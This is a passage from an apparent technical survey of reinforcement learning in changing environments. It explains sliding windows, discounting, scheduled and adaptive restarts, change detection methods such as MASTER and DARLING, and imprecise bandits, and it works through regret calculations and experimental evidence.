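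If the agent probes once every $m$ steps, it makes $10{,}000/m$ probes, and each costs 0.2, for a total of $2{,}000/m$. After a rise it needs $50m$ steps to collect 50 probes and loses 0.1 on each of them, which adds $5m$:

$$\text{cost}(m)\approx\frac{2{,}000}{m}+5m$$

The total loss is lowest at $m=20$, where it is 200, 100 from each part. An agent that never checks loses 0.1 on each of the 10,000 steps, or 1,000 in total.

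| Steps between probes | Cost of probing | Cost of noticing late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 25 | 425 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 80 | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| Never probes | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The calculation simplifies a good deal. It places the rise at the very start of the 10,000 steps, which makes never checking look as bad as possible. It counts a loss for every probe, even after the rise, when probes no longer lose reward. It ignores false alarms, in which 50 lucky results lead the agent to switch to an action that hasn't improved. It also assumes that there is only one alternative to test and that the agent knows in advance how large the changes are and how often they come.

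The calculation also assumes the rise is certain. If the action's reward rises in only a fraction $q$ of the periods, noticing late loses $5qm$ on average, and the lowest possible total loss is $200\sqrt{q}$, compared with $1{,}000q$ for never checking. The two are equal at $q=0.04$, so this agent does better never checking if the chance of an improvement is below one in 25.

If possible changes are four times as rare, the agent should probe half as often. In general, the best interval between probes and the reward lost per change both grow with the square root of the time between changes. With $J$ changes in $T$ steps, the total lost reward is then proportional to $J\sqrt{T/J}=\sqrt{JT}$. The limit that Garivier and Moulines proved also contains $\sqrt{T}$.

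### Windows, discounting and scheduled restarts

An agent can keep testing actions that look worse by probing them at fixed intervals. Most algorithms get the same effect by making the agent forget old results. An action it hasn't tried lately then becomes uncertain again, so the agent retries it under the optimistic rule.

A *sliding window* keeps only the last $w$ steps. Garivier and Moulines calculate both the average and the bonus in the UCB formula from only those steps. They replace $\log t$ with $\log w$ once the window is full. In the example with success rates of 80% and 60%, an agent with a window of 1,000 steps tries the weaker action about 51 times in every 1,000 steps, and it keeps doing so however long it runs.

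*Discounting* gradually reduces the weight of old results. In discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, each result loses a constant fraction of its weight at every step. If each result starts with a weight of 1 and loses 0.1% per step, the total weight of all past results never exceeds 1,000, so the effect is comparable to using a window of 1,000 steps.

The proof for the sliding window has the same two parts as the checking calculation. With $J$ change points in $T$ steps, the number of times the agent picks a given action when it isn't the best is at most about

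$$C\,\frac{T\log w}{w}+wJ$$

where $C$ depends on how close the action comes to the best one. The first part is the cost of repeated testing. The second is there because up to $w$ steps after each change point the window still holds outdated results. The best window is of the order of $\sqrt{T\log T/J}$, which gives a regret of the order of $\sqrt{JT\log T}$. That is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ of the lower limit. Discounted UCB comes within a factor of $\log T$.

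In the simulation with three actions, the two forgetful versions lost much less time after the changes than UCB-1 did. They also did better than Exp3.S, an algorithm that chooses at random and was designed for adversarial rewards. In a second simulation, one of two actions rose and fell in smooth cycles. The forgetful versions followed the cycles, while UCB-1 failed to identify the better action. However, Garivier and Moulines tuned the settings to the known length of the run and number of change points, which made the conditions favourable.

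*Scheduled restarts* discard everything at fixed times. Besbes and colleagues use this approach in Rexp3, the policy that attains their best possible rate. Rexp3 is built on Exp3, which gives each action a weight and draws actions with probabilities that depend on the weights, with a small minimum probability for every action. Exp3 divides each reward by the probability of the chosen action before adding it to that action's record. A reward from an action chosen only one time in 20 therefore counts 20 times, so on average rare actions get full credit. Rexp3 runs Exp3 for a block of $\Delta$ steps, sets all weights back to equal, and starts again.

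### How often to restart

As described in the first section, Besbes and colleagues argued that no policy can guarantee dynamic regret below the order of $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ (leaving aside the number of actions), where $V$ is the variation budget. A similar argument explains why restarting attains this rate.

Within one block, Exp3 loses about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ compared with the best single action for that block. There are $T/\Delta$ blocks, so this loss adds up to $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$.

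But the best single action may itself fall behind as rewards change. If no expected reward changes by more than $v$ in total during a block, an action that is best at one moment of the block is never more than $2v$ behind the leader at any other moment. The loss from keeping to it is at most $2v\Delta$. Added up over all blocks, the changes cannot exceed $V$, so

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{T}{\sqrt{\Delta}}+2V\Delta$$

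Short blocks make the first term large because the agent is always relearning, and long blocks make the second large because the agent relies on outdated results. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when $\Delta=(T/V)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then on the order of $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

With a million steps and a budget of 1, each block should last about 10,000 steps. The agent restarts about 100 times and loses on the order of 10,000 in total, or 0.01 per step.

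A single abrupt change causes much less regret. For one change point in a million steps, $\sqrt{JT}$ is only 1,000. A budget of 1 leads to more regret in the worst case because it allows about 100 changes of 0.01 each, which are too small for the agent to identify before the next one arrives. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, report that the best achievable rate in most settings is the lower of two figures, one based on the number of changes and the other on their total size. The first is lower when there are a few large changes, and the second when there are many tiny ones.

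Besbes and colleagues checked the rate by simulating two actions whose success rates rose and fell in opposite directions. They kept the budget at 3, varied the length of the run from 3,000 to 40,000 steps, and repeated each run 20,000 times. Regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. The fit was looser when the budget grew with run length. With a budget proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, the formula predicts an exponent of 0.83, but the measured exponent was 0.92. The runs may have been too short for the formula to describe them well.

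### When the agent has to travel to test

In a bandit problem the agent can test any action at any time, but in an MDP it must first reach a state where that action is available, and it may have to give up reward on the way. For example, a driver who wants to know whether a bridge has reopened has to drive to the bridge.

Suppose each probe in the earlier calculation required a ten-step detour that lost 0.2 per step. The loss from probing would then be $20{,}000/m$, the best interval would rise from 20 to about 63 steps, and the total loss would rise from 200 to about 630. The agent would also have to plan the detour with a model that may be out of date.

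*Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) measures how hard it is to move between states by the *diameter* of the MDP. The diameter is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest.

Cheung and colleagues start from UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch and colleagues (2010) for fixed MDPs. UCRL2 builds an ambiguity set from data, much as a robust agent does, but plans for the best member of the set instead of the worst. If a poorly known region could plausibly be rich in reward and easy to reach, the agent goes there. Cheung and colleagues show that the obvious adaptation to a changing environment, building the set from a sliding window as in a bandit problem, can fail badly.

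Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors. Exactly one is unlocked at any time, but which one changes now and then. The agent can always leave in one step by picking the right door. But it may try the first door while that one is locked, and the second only after the change, when the second is locked instead. The window then contains only failures at both doors, so the estimated model is a room with no way out, even though one door was always unlocked.

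An ambiguity set around these estimates still allows each door a small chance of opening. This chance is on the order of $1/\sqrt{w}$ for $w$ recent observations, so even under the most favourable model in the set, reaching the next room takes about $\sqrt{w}$ steps. With a window of 10,000 steps, that is about 100 steps instead of one. A longer window makes the problem worse, because more failures make the agent more certain. An agent with such a model may stay where it is and never collect the results that would correct the model.

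Their remedy is to widen the ambiguity set for the transition probabilities by a fixed amount $\eta$, beyond what sampling error requires. If $\eta$ is 0.1, each door may open with a probability of at least 0.05, whatever the window contains, and the agent expects to get out within 20 steps. (They measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the differences in the probabilities of all next states, so moving 0.05 from "stay" to "leave" counts twice.)

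Widening has a price, since the agent chases possibilities that the data don't support. The proof keeps this price under control by distinguishing two cases. If the current transition probabilities lie inside the widened set, the set contains a model with a small diameter, and the agent's plan is sound. If they lie outside it, they must have changed by a substantial amount during the window, and the variation budget allows that only a limited number of times. With the best window and the best $\eta$, the dynamic regret is of the order of

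$$D\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,V^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $D$ is the largest diameter at any time, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the average number of actions per state, and $V$ the sum of the variation budgets for rewards and transitions.

The extra optimism is unnecessary if, for any two states, some action leads from the first to the second with at least a fixed minimum probability. Ordinary confidence intervals are then wide enough. Cheung and colleagues show that stock control for a single product meets this condition under a mild assumption about demand.

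### Restarting without losing everything

Restarts work in MDPs too. RestartQ-UCB, by Mao and colleagues (2022), handles problems that come in episodes of $H$ steps. It doesn't estimate transition probabilities. Instead it keeps a table with one estimated value for each action in each state at each step of the episode. Every value starts at the highest return that is possible from there, and falls as results come in. An action that the agent hasn't tried still has its maximum value, so the agent will try it sooner or later. At scheduled times the algorithm sets the whole table back to the maximum. Its dynamic regret is of the order of

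$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\,V^{1/3}\,H\,T^{2/3}$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. The dependence on $V$ and $T$ is the same as in a bandit problem, and so is the best time between restarts, which is proportional to $(T/V)^{2/3}$.

This rate is close to the best possible in the worst case, but most environments are easier. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* identifies two ways in which scheduled restarts are wasteful. They happen whether or not anything has changed, and they erase knowledge that is still accurate along with knowledge that is outdated. The researchers tried three alternatives.

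The variation budgets limit how much an action's true value can have changed. In a *partial restart*, the agent adds that limit to the action's learned value instead of resetting the value to the maximum. This saves a lot of exploration where rewards are rare, because learned values there may be far below the maximum.

With *adaptive restarts*, the agent restarts learning only when doing so looks worthwhile. It records its reward while learning, its best reward so far, and its current reward, each over a period of the same length. Suppose these are 50, 90 and 70, and ten periods remain. Continuing would yield about 700, while restarting would yield about 50 + 9 × 90 = 860, so the agent restarts. With only two periods left, both options would yield about 140, so restarting gains nothing.

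*Selective restarts* go further and adjust only the table entries on the path to a state whose estimated value has changed.

The tests used two small environments. One was generated at random, and the other was a sort of combination lock, which is hard to explore because rewards are rare. Compared with RestartQ-UCB, adaptive and partial restarts together cut dynamic regret by 74% in the randomly generated environment and by 45% in the lock with abrupt changes. Selective restarts, combined with a different learning algorithm, cut it by 91% in the lock.

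These gains are large, but the evidence is thin, with five repetitions of each trial and no new guarantees. Partial restarts require known variation budgets. With selective restarts, regret began to accumulate again later in the run. The 91% also doesn't isolate the effect of the selective restarts, because they ran on a different algorithm.

Adaptive restarts respond to a fall in the agent's own reward, so they miss a change that improves another option but leaves that reward as it was. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest combining adaptive restarts with scheduled ones at longer intervals. Scheduled restarts make the agent retry options it has abandoned, although they look wasteful when nothing has changed.

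RestartQ-UCB's exploration bonus depends on a setting that is meant to be a small probability. The researchers got the best results by setting it to 2, which removes the bonus and means the proofs no longer hold. The high starting values after each restart apparently provided all the exploration needed in these small environments.

### Continuing tasks and physical control

RestartQ-UCB returns to a starting state after every episode. Many tasks, such as managing traffic or stock, continue indefinitely, so the natural goal is a high average reward per step. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the reward. Practitioners often use these methods, but there was little theory for changing environments. Their algorithm combines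 restarts with learning rates chosen to suit the pace of change. A higher learning rate makes the agent follow recent results more closely, so raising it is another way to forget older ones. The algorithm's dynamic regret is of order $S^{1/2}A^{1/2}V^{1/6}T^{5/6}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Robots have continuous states and movements, so a table of states does not work for them. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* instead uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The agent earns a bonus for visiting states where this uncertainty is high, which is another form of optimism.

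An agent's stated uncertainty depends on where it has collected data, not on how long ago. A robot that explored a movement thoroughly last month still has a confident model of it, even if its motors have since worn down. The stated uncertainty covers only part of the prediction error and leaves out the part caused by drift since the data were collected. An agent with outdated data is then wrong about the movement, and its stated uncertainty gives it no reason to try the movement again.

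Discarding old data, by restarts or by a sliding window, fixes both problems. If the agent keeps the last $h$ episodes out of $N$, and $P$ is the variation budget for the dynamics, regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{h}}+h^{3/2}P$$

when one leaves out a factor for the complexity of the model. With $h$ proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ and a fixed budget, regret grows as $N^{3/4}$.

The researchers tested this on a simulated pendulum and two simulated walking robots whose motors gradually weakened. While the motors were at full strength, keeping all data worked as well as discarding some. Once the motors began to weaken, the agent that kept everything accumulated much more regret. The researchers also taught a real radio-controlled car to park. At full throttle the best manoeuvre was to slide into place, but from the 14th episode the available throttle declined until only ordinary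 parking was possible. After 30 episodes, only the agent with restarts could still park.

The use of a car makes this some of the most convincing evidence for deliberate forgetting, although the team tuned the restart interval. In every test, power declined gradually, so old data never became useful again. The decline affected movements the agent was already making, so the tests do not show whether the agent would have discovered an improvement in a movement it had given up.

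The table compares the guarantees for a fixed amount of change, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column shows how many times longer the run must be to halve the guaranteed loss per step.

| Setting | Method | Regret grows as | Run length to halve the loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed number of changes | Sliding-window UCB | $T^{1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Bandit, fixed variation budget | Rexp3 | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 times |
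| MDP in episodes | RestartQ-UCB | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 times |
| MDP without episodes | Sliding window with widened set | $T^{3/4}$ | 16 times |
| MDP without episodes | Policy gradient with restarts | $T^{5/6}$ | 64 times |
| Continuous control in episodes | Gaussian process with restarts | $N^{3/4}$ | 16 times |

These are upper limits, so a higher exponent doesn't prove that a method is worse. The bandit rates cannot be improved by much, but the slower rates further down may partly reflect how hard those methods are to analyse. Neural policies have few guarantees of this kind. They often keep exploring through an entropy bonus, a reward for random behaviour, which a later section covers.

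### Change that never slows

All the rates in the table imply that the loss per step approaches zero, but only because the total change $V$ is fixed as the run gets longer, so the environment changes less per step on average. If the environment keeps changing by $v$ per step, then $V=vT$, and $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ becomes $v^{1/3}T$, which grows in proportion to time.

In the checking example, the agent's regret grows by about 200 every 10,000 steps. What it learned about the last change doesn't help it notice the next one, so its regret per step stays at 0.02 however long it runs. Garivier and Moulines find the same for sliding windows. If change points keep arriving at a steady rate, the best window has a fixed length, and a run twice as long has twice the regret.

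Gerogiannis and colleagues describe the conditions needed to do better, though few real environments are certain to meet them. Under continuous drift, the environment's rate of change must fall towards zero quickly enough. Under abrupt changes, the stable periods between changes must get longer as the run continues.

An agent can still be useful when its regret grows in proportion to time. One that loses 0.02 per step does much better than one that never checks the other actions and loses 0.1. But the minimum loss per step falls slowly as drift slows. It depends on the cube root of $v$, so drift must become eight times slower to halve it. A drift of 0.001 per step gives a minimum loss on the order of 0.1 per step, and a drift of 0.000001 still gives about 0.01.

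Choosing any of these windows, discount rates or restart schedules also requires knowing how much the environment changes. In the checking example, an agent that expects changes 16 times too often probes every 5 steps, and one that expects them 16 times too rarely probes every 80. Either mistake raises the total loss from 200 to 425. In MDPs a wrong guess can matter more. If an agent using Cheung and colleagues' algorithm doesn't know the variation budget and uses a default window, the bound on its regret grows roughly in proportion to the budget instead of its fourth root. Sixteen times as much change can then raise the bound by a factor of up to about 16, compared with a factor of two for a well-chosen window.

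## Can an agent cope when it does not know how often things change?

The best window length and restart schedule depend on how much the environment changes over the whole run, including the future, so an agent rarely knows enough when it has to choose them. Past data give a usable estimate only if the environment keeps changing at the same pace.

The agent could instead learn the window length by trial and error. Cheung and colleagues do this with a bandit algorithm that treats each length as an action and favours those that yield the most reward. But the agent can only judge a length by using it for a while, and meanwhile it learns little about the others. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) put the resulting extra regret at the order of $T^{3/4}$. Over a million steps that is about 32,000, ignoring constants, while the regret from a single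 change point can be as low as about 1,000.

The agent can also look for evidence of a change and restart only when it finds some. It then doesn't need to predict how many changes will come, but it must recognise them reliably.

### False alarms and delay

Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. Observations arrive one at a time, their distribution may change at an unknown moment, and a detector has to raise an alarm soon after it does. A more sensitive detector shortens the time the agent spends acting on outdated knowledge, but it also raises more false alarms in response to chance variation, and each false alarm makes the agent discard knowledge that was still accurate.

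One standard detector is the generalised likelihood ratio test, which Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, use for reinforcement learning. It splits the $n$ results so far at every possible point and checks whether two separate averages explain them much better than one. For successes and failures, it raises an alarm when

$$\max_{t<n}\Bigl[t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:t},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-t)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{t+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\Bigr]\;\ge\;\log\frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta}$$

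Here $\hat\mu_{a:b}$ is the average of results $a$ to $b$, and $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)=x\log\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-y}$ measures how poorly a success rate of $y$ fits an observed rate of $x$. The designer sets $\delta$, the target probability of a false alarm.

Suppose an action succeeds in 80 of its first 100 tries, and then its success rate falls to 30%. With $\delta = 0.0045$, the alarm comes after about 30 more tries if the results match the new rate. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the delay only to just under 40 tries, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of $\delta$.

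Small changes are much harder to detect. If the success rate falls only to 70%, the detector will probably never raise an alarm, because 100 tries are too few to show that the rate used to be higher. It would need about 1,300 tries on each side of the change.

The delay also depends on how often the agent tries the action. If it tries a rejected action once every 20 steps, 30 tries take 600 steps. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) lists several bandit algorithms that combine a detector with restarts and schedule exploration to find changes that would otherwise stay hidden. Li and Hsieh (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, reduce this exploration over time and don't need to know the number of changes. In their problem, each action's rewards depend on a state that moves at random.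 They measure regret against the same learner restarted at the true change points, so this regret includes only the losses from exploration and late detection.

### Learners at several time scales

Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, detects changes without testing each action separately. It works with many existing learners, as long as they supply an optimistic estimate of the best available reward at every step. For UCB, this estimate is the highest sum of any action's average reward and its exploration bonus.

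In a stable environment, with high probability, the estimate is at least as high as the best policy's expected reward and exceeds the learner's rewards by at most $\rho(t)$ on average over $t$ steps, where $\rho(t)$ is typically of the order of $1/\sqrt t$. If either condition stops holding, the environment must have changed.

A *shortfall test* checks whether the learner's favourite option has got worse, and restarts everything if rewards fall too far below the optimistic estimates. This test can't detect that a rejected option has improved, because the learner rarely tries it. MASTER therefore starts fresh copies of the learner from time to time, which explore all the options again. An *improvement test* restarts everything if a copy earns much more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far, which should be an upper limit if nothing has changed.

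MASTER runs in blocks that double in length until a test fires, then restarts with the shortest block. In a block of 1,024 steps, one copy covers the whole block. If $\rho(t)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, MASTER also divides the block into 4 pieces of 256 steps and starts a fresh copy in each with probability 1/2. It does the same for every shorter power-of-two length and the one in between, so each of the 64 pieces of 16 steps gets a fresh copy with probability 1/8. Where copies overlap, only the shortest one acts and learns, while the others pause. This mix of lengths lets MASTER find large improvements early with short copies and confirm small ones with longer copies.

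Wei and Luo claimed that dynamic regret stays within the order of

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{JT},\;V^{1/3}T^{2/3}\right\}$$

for at least one change point, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. As before, $J$ is the number of change points, $V$ the variation budget and $T$ the number of steps or episodes. This is the best possible rate even for an agent that knows $J$ and $V$. For MDPs without episodes, MASTER reaches this rate if the agent knows the largest diameter, and otherwise pays an extra $T^{3/4}$.

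Researchers had already achieved such results for bandits, but with methods specific to those problems. MASTER was meant to achieve them for a wide range of learners and environments.

### When can MASTER's tests fire?

In their 2024 paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues examined the constants and logarithms that the formula above leaves out. The improvement test fires when the difference in average reward reaches $9\hat\rho$, and the shortfall test when it reaches $3\hat\rho$, where

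$$\hat\rho(t)=6\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\log(T/\delta)\,\rho(t)$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no difference can exceed 1. The table shows the lowest possible values of the two thresholds under the most favourable assumptions, and the smallest loss per step that MASTER's regret bound can guarantee.

| Steps in the run | Improvement threshold | Shortfall threshold | Guaranteed maximum loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
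| 1 million | 15.6 | 5.2 | 1,445 |
| 1 billion | 1.09 | 0.36 | 152 |
| 1 trillion | 0.06 | 0.02 | 11 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.7 |

In a run of a million steps, neither test can fire, whatever happens in the environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that the run must last at least 1.24 billion steps for both thresholds to be reachable. At one decision per second, that is about 39 years. By the same formula, the shortfall test alone could fire after about 80 million steps. For a bandit with two actions, they put the minimum at 143 billion steps, because the thresholds that Wei and Luo propose for bandits are even higher.

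The regret bound is uninformative for even longer. An agent can never lose more than 1 per step, and the bound falls below 1 per step only after about $4\times10^{14}$ steps.

These results mean that in any realistic run MASTER behaves like an agent that restarts at random times. They don't contradict the claimed rate, which concerns growth in very long runs. A designer could lower the thresholds, but would then lose the guarantee. In simulated bandit problems with abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that algorithms using quickest change detection consistently outperformed MASTER.

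In the *DARLING* paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues also claim that MASTER's proof contains an error. At the start of each block, MASTER randomly decides when to launch fresh copies. To calculate how soon a suitable copy will appear, the proof uses those launch probabilities but considers only cases where the block is still running. Whether it is still running depends partly on which copies were launched, because copies can trigger the tests that end it. The paper argues that in these cases the original probabilities therefore no longer apply, and the launches are no longer independent of one another.

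In the main text of their paper, they say the error is impossible to fix, as far as they know. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they doubt that there is an easy repair but leave room for a completely different proof. They are also presenting a competing method, so an independent check would be valuable. The calculation in the table doesn't depend on their claim.

### Separating detection from learning

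DARLING (Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning) also wraps around an existing learner, but it tests the environment directly. In most episodes the learner acts and learns as usual, but at regular intervals DARLING inserts a probing episode, in which it picks every action at random and uses the results only to look for changes.

DARLING keeps a record of the rewards for each combination of state, action and step in the episode. For each combination, it also keeps a record for every possible next state, adding a 1 if the agent arrived there and a 0 if it didn't. A change in a transition probability then changes the average of a record, just as a change in reward does. The detector tests a record after every new entry. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING resets the learner and clears all the records at the end of the episode.

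The random probes cover the actions that the learner avoids. Because the probes are kept separate, the data that trigger restarts are independent of the data used for learning, so the learner's guarantee for a stable environment still holds between restarts.

The probing rate requires the same compromise as in the previous section. The best rate is proportional to $\sqrt{J/T}$, but the agent doesn't know $J$, so DARLING uses the number of its own restarts so far. It probes rarely at first, and twice as often after three restarts. If alarms are accurate, the rewards lost to probing and to delay both stay within the order of $\sqrt{JT}$. The agent still needs to know $T$, the number of episodes in the run.

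### What the guarantee requires

Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that for episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, every algorithm has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{S\,A\,H^{3}\,J\,T}$$

Their argument resembles the one by Besbes and colleagues, but it uses $J+1$ equal periods. In each period, one action in one state at one step gives a slightly better chance of reaching a rewarding state. The unavoidable loss in a period of $T/(J+1)$ episodes is of the order of $\sqrt{SAH^3T/(J+1)}$, and adding up the losses over all $J+1$ periods gives the formula.

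With a suitable learner, DARLING matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. Its guaranteed regret doubles when the number of changes quadruples. In large problems where rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features, the limit is $d\sqrt{H^3JT}$. DARLING also matches this limit under similar conditions, by testing only $d$ suitable combinations of state and action at each step.

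One condition is that change points are far enough apart for the agent to collect enough probes before and after each. Otherwise a change may go undetected, and the records will mix results from several periods. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that proofs for restart methods in bandit problems usually depend on such assumptions.

The other condition is that random actions must reach every state with at least a minimum probability. If the agent can get to a state only by choosing the right one of two actions 20 times in a row, about one probing episode in a million gets there. The guarantee covers such a case only if the environment stays unchanged for many millions of episodes at a time.

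DARLING doesn't require the number of changes as an input, but it still requires the changes to be rare enough to detect. An agent usually can't check in advance whether they are, either.

### How well does it work?

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING in ten simulated environments, five with small tables of states and five with linear structure. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes. Changes came at random, averaging about 9, 76 or 660 per run depending on the setting. They report that DARLING earned the highest total reward in every test with abrupt changes, and that it also did well under drift, which its theory doesn't cover. Almost all of these tests violated the proof's conditions.

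This is broader evidence than exists for most methods in this area, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from detecting changes. DARLING used a newer learner than some of its competitors, and that learner might have done better even without restarts.

The published settings make this a serious concern. The paper gives the initial share of probing episodes as

$$\alpha_1=\frac{\sqrt{SAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,\log^2 T}$$

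One environment is a version of the combination lock from the previous section, with ten states, two actions and five steps. The formula prescribes one probing episode in about 5,200, or ten in the whole run. At the published alarm threshold, the detector needs at least 14 results for the same action in the same state before it can raise an alarm. So either the researchers probed more often than the formula prescribes, or DARLING never restarted in this environment and its lead came from the learner.

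False alarms are another risk, because DARLING runs so many tests. In an environment with four connected rooms, 40 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it needs 1,600 reward records and 64,000 transition records. The proof keeps the total risk low by setting the false-alarm probability for each record below $1/T$, or 0.00002. The experiments used $1/\sqrt T$, about 0.0045, which is low for one record but could still allow frequent false alarms across all 65,600.

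### Ignoring changes that don't matter

An agent that restarts its learning when it detects a change can do so unnecessarily, even when the change is real. Suppose route A succeeds 80% of the time and route B's success rate rises from 20% to 60%. The change is large and easy to detect, but A is still the better route, and an agent that restarts has to learn this again.

Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only changes that make a restart worthwhile. Roughly, a *significant shift* has occurred once every action, over some stretch since the last such shift, has earned less than the best one by more than chance could explain. For $K$ actions and a stretch of $n$ steps, the total shortfall has to reach about $\sqrt{Kn}$. With two actions that differ by 0.1 per step, that takes about 200 steps. The agent can safely keep using an action whose shortfall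 hasn't reached this threshold.

Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K\tilde JT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\tilde J$ is the number of significant shifts plus one. It doesn't need to know $\tilde J$. If rewards change 100 times but the best action stays the same, $\tilde J$ is 1, and the regret bound is about a tenth of what it would be if every change counted.

This result applies to bandits, where the agent can test any action immediately. In an MDP, a change in one state can alter the value of actions many steps earlier, so it is harder to tell which changes matter. DARLING restarts after any change it detects.

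### Changes that the current policy cannot reveal

In some systems, a controller can detect changes without probing. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* considers a controller that holds an output steady. When the controller works well, only random noise remains in the output, so extra variation is a sign that the system has changed. This method detects only changes that affect the output under the controller's current behaviour.

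At the other extreme, a change may have no effect on what the agent observes. A driver who travels only by day can't notice that the headlights have failed. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change *dormant*. Under the current policy, every sequence of observations is as probable as it was before the change, so no detector can find the change in that data, however sensitive it is or however long it runs. A dormant change doesn't affect current rewards, but it may matter a great deal when the task changes.

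The study covers robots and other machines in which one part, such as a motor, may have weakened. The agent can run a limited number of tests before it learns its next task. It chooses from a library of short diagnostic movements, each designed to exercise one part, and compares the machine's response with the responses predicted for a healthy part and a weakened one. It uses the result to update the probability that each part is faulty. It then picks the movement that it predicts will most reduce expected future loss relative to the resources it uses.

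The size of the response also shows how much strength remains. The agent uses this information only when the response fits a fault better than a healthy part, so that it doesn't mistake random noise for damage. It then strengthens its commands to compensate. If the agent is certain that a motor has half its strength left, it doubles the command. If the remaining strength is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, the best multiplier is slightly lower, at about 1.92, because overshooting also hurts performance.

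Before the agent knows which task it will face, it prepares a policy for each possible task and a cautious lower estimate of that policy's return. Once it learns the task, it uses the policy for that task if the estimate is high enough, and a safe fallback policy otherwise.

Nguyen and Huynh compared this method with seven other ways of choosing tests, using the same budget. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, it detected 75% of faults, compared with 33.5% for the best alternative and 8.5% for random tests. On a simulated humanoid, it detected 16.5%, while one alternative detected 24%. Across four robots, when the weakened part kept 35% of its strength, the method's average return on a normalised scale was 0.94, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative.

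The advantage disappeared for mild faults in two other simulators. With 70% of the strength remaining, two of the alternatives did equally well because the response was hard to distinguish from noise. The lower estimates were also unreliable. They were too high about 15% of the time in one set of tests and about 27% of the time in another, with degrees of damage that the calibration hadn't covered.

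The method depends on the designer knowing what could go wrong. It assumes that at most one part has changed, that any change has made the part weaker, and that the designer has a diagnostic movement for each part and a model of how a healthy machine responds. DARLING's random probes don't require this knowledge, but they may take far too long to reach the part that has failed.

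## Can an agent learn when only the limits on the environment are fixed?

Restart methods work when the environment stays the same long enough between changes for the agent to learn its probabilities, but some environments change too often. For example, when a city sets its traffic lights each morning, drivers' choices depend on the weather, the films showing and the light settings themselves, so the probabilities may differ every day. Some things may still stay constant, such as the average number of trips people make. An agent can learn these and plan for the worst case in everything else.

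*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) turns this idea into a bandit problem. Each action has a fixed ambiguity set of distributions over outcomes, but the agent doesn't know these sets. In each round the agent picks an action, and *nature*, meaning whatever determines the outcomes, can pick any distribution from that action's set. Nature's choice may depend on the action and on everything that happened before. The agent has to learn the sets, which the designer would supply in a robust MDP.

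Kosoy's simplest traffic example has three roads: one from people's homes to the beach, one from the homes to the cinema, and one that crosses both. The agent sets how long each light stays red or green and tries to keep total waiting time low. The average number of trips on the third road and the average number of leisure trips from the homes are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema can change daily in any way. The agent sees the number of trips on every road, so it can estimate the two averages and choose the settings that work best under the worst split.

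Ordinary bandit methods fail here because the split has no fixed distribution. Methods for adversarial rewards don't need one, but with infinitely many possible light settings they need the reward to vary regularly from one setting to the next. That condition could fail if, for example, drivers all change their plans when a red light becomes one second longer. Kosoy requires only the limits to vary regularly with the action.

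### The benchmark is a guaranteed reward

Suppose action 1 pays between 0.4 and 0.9 on average, and action 2 between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent that knew these limits could guarantee itself 0.5 per round by always taking action 2. Kosoy measures regret against this guaranteed reward. If $\mathcal{P}_a$ is the ambiguity set of action $a$ and $r$ the reward, then over $T$ rounds

$$\text{regret}=T\,\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_a}\mathbb{E}_p[r]\;-\;\min_{\text{nature}}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Bigr]$$

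The second minimum covers everything nature can do within the limits.

Over 10,000 rounds the benchmark is 5,000. Suppose both actions stay at their lower ends throughout. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 4,000, so its regret is 1,000. An agent that switches to action 2 after 100 rounds earns 4,990, so its regret is 10.

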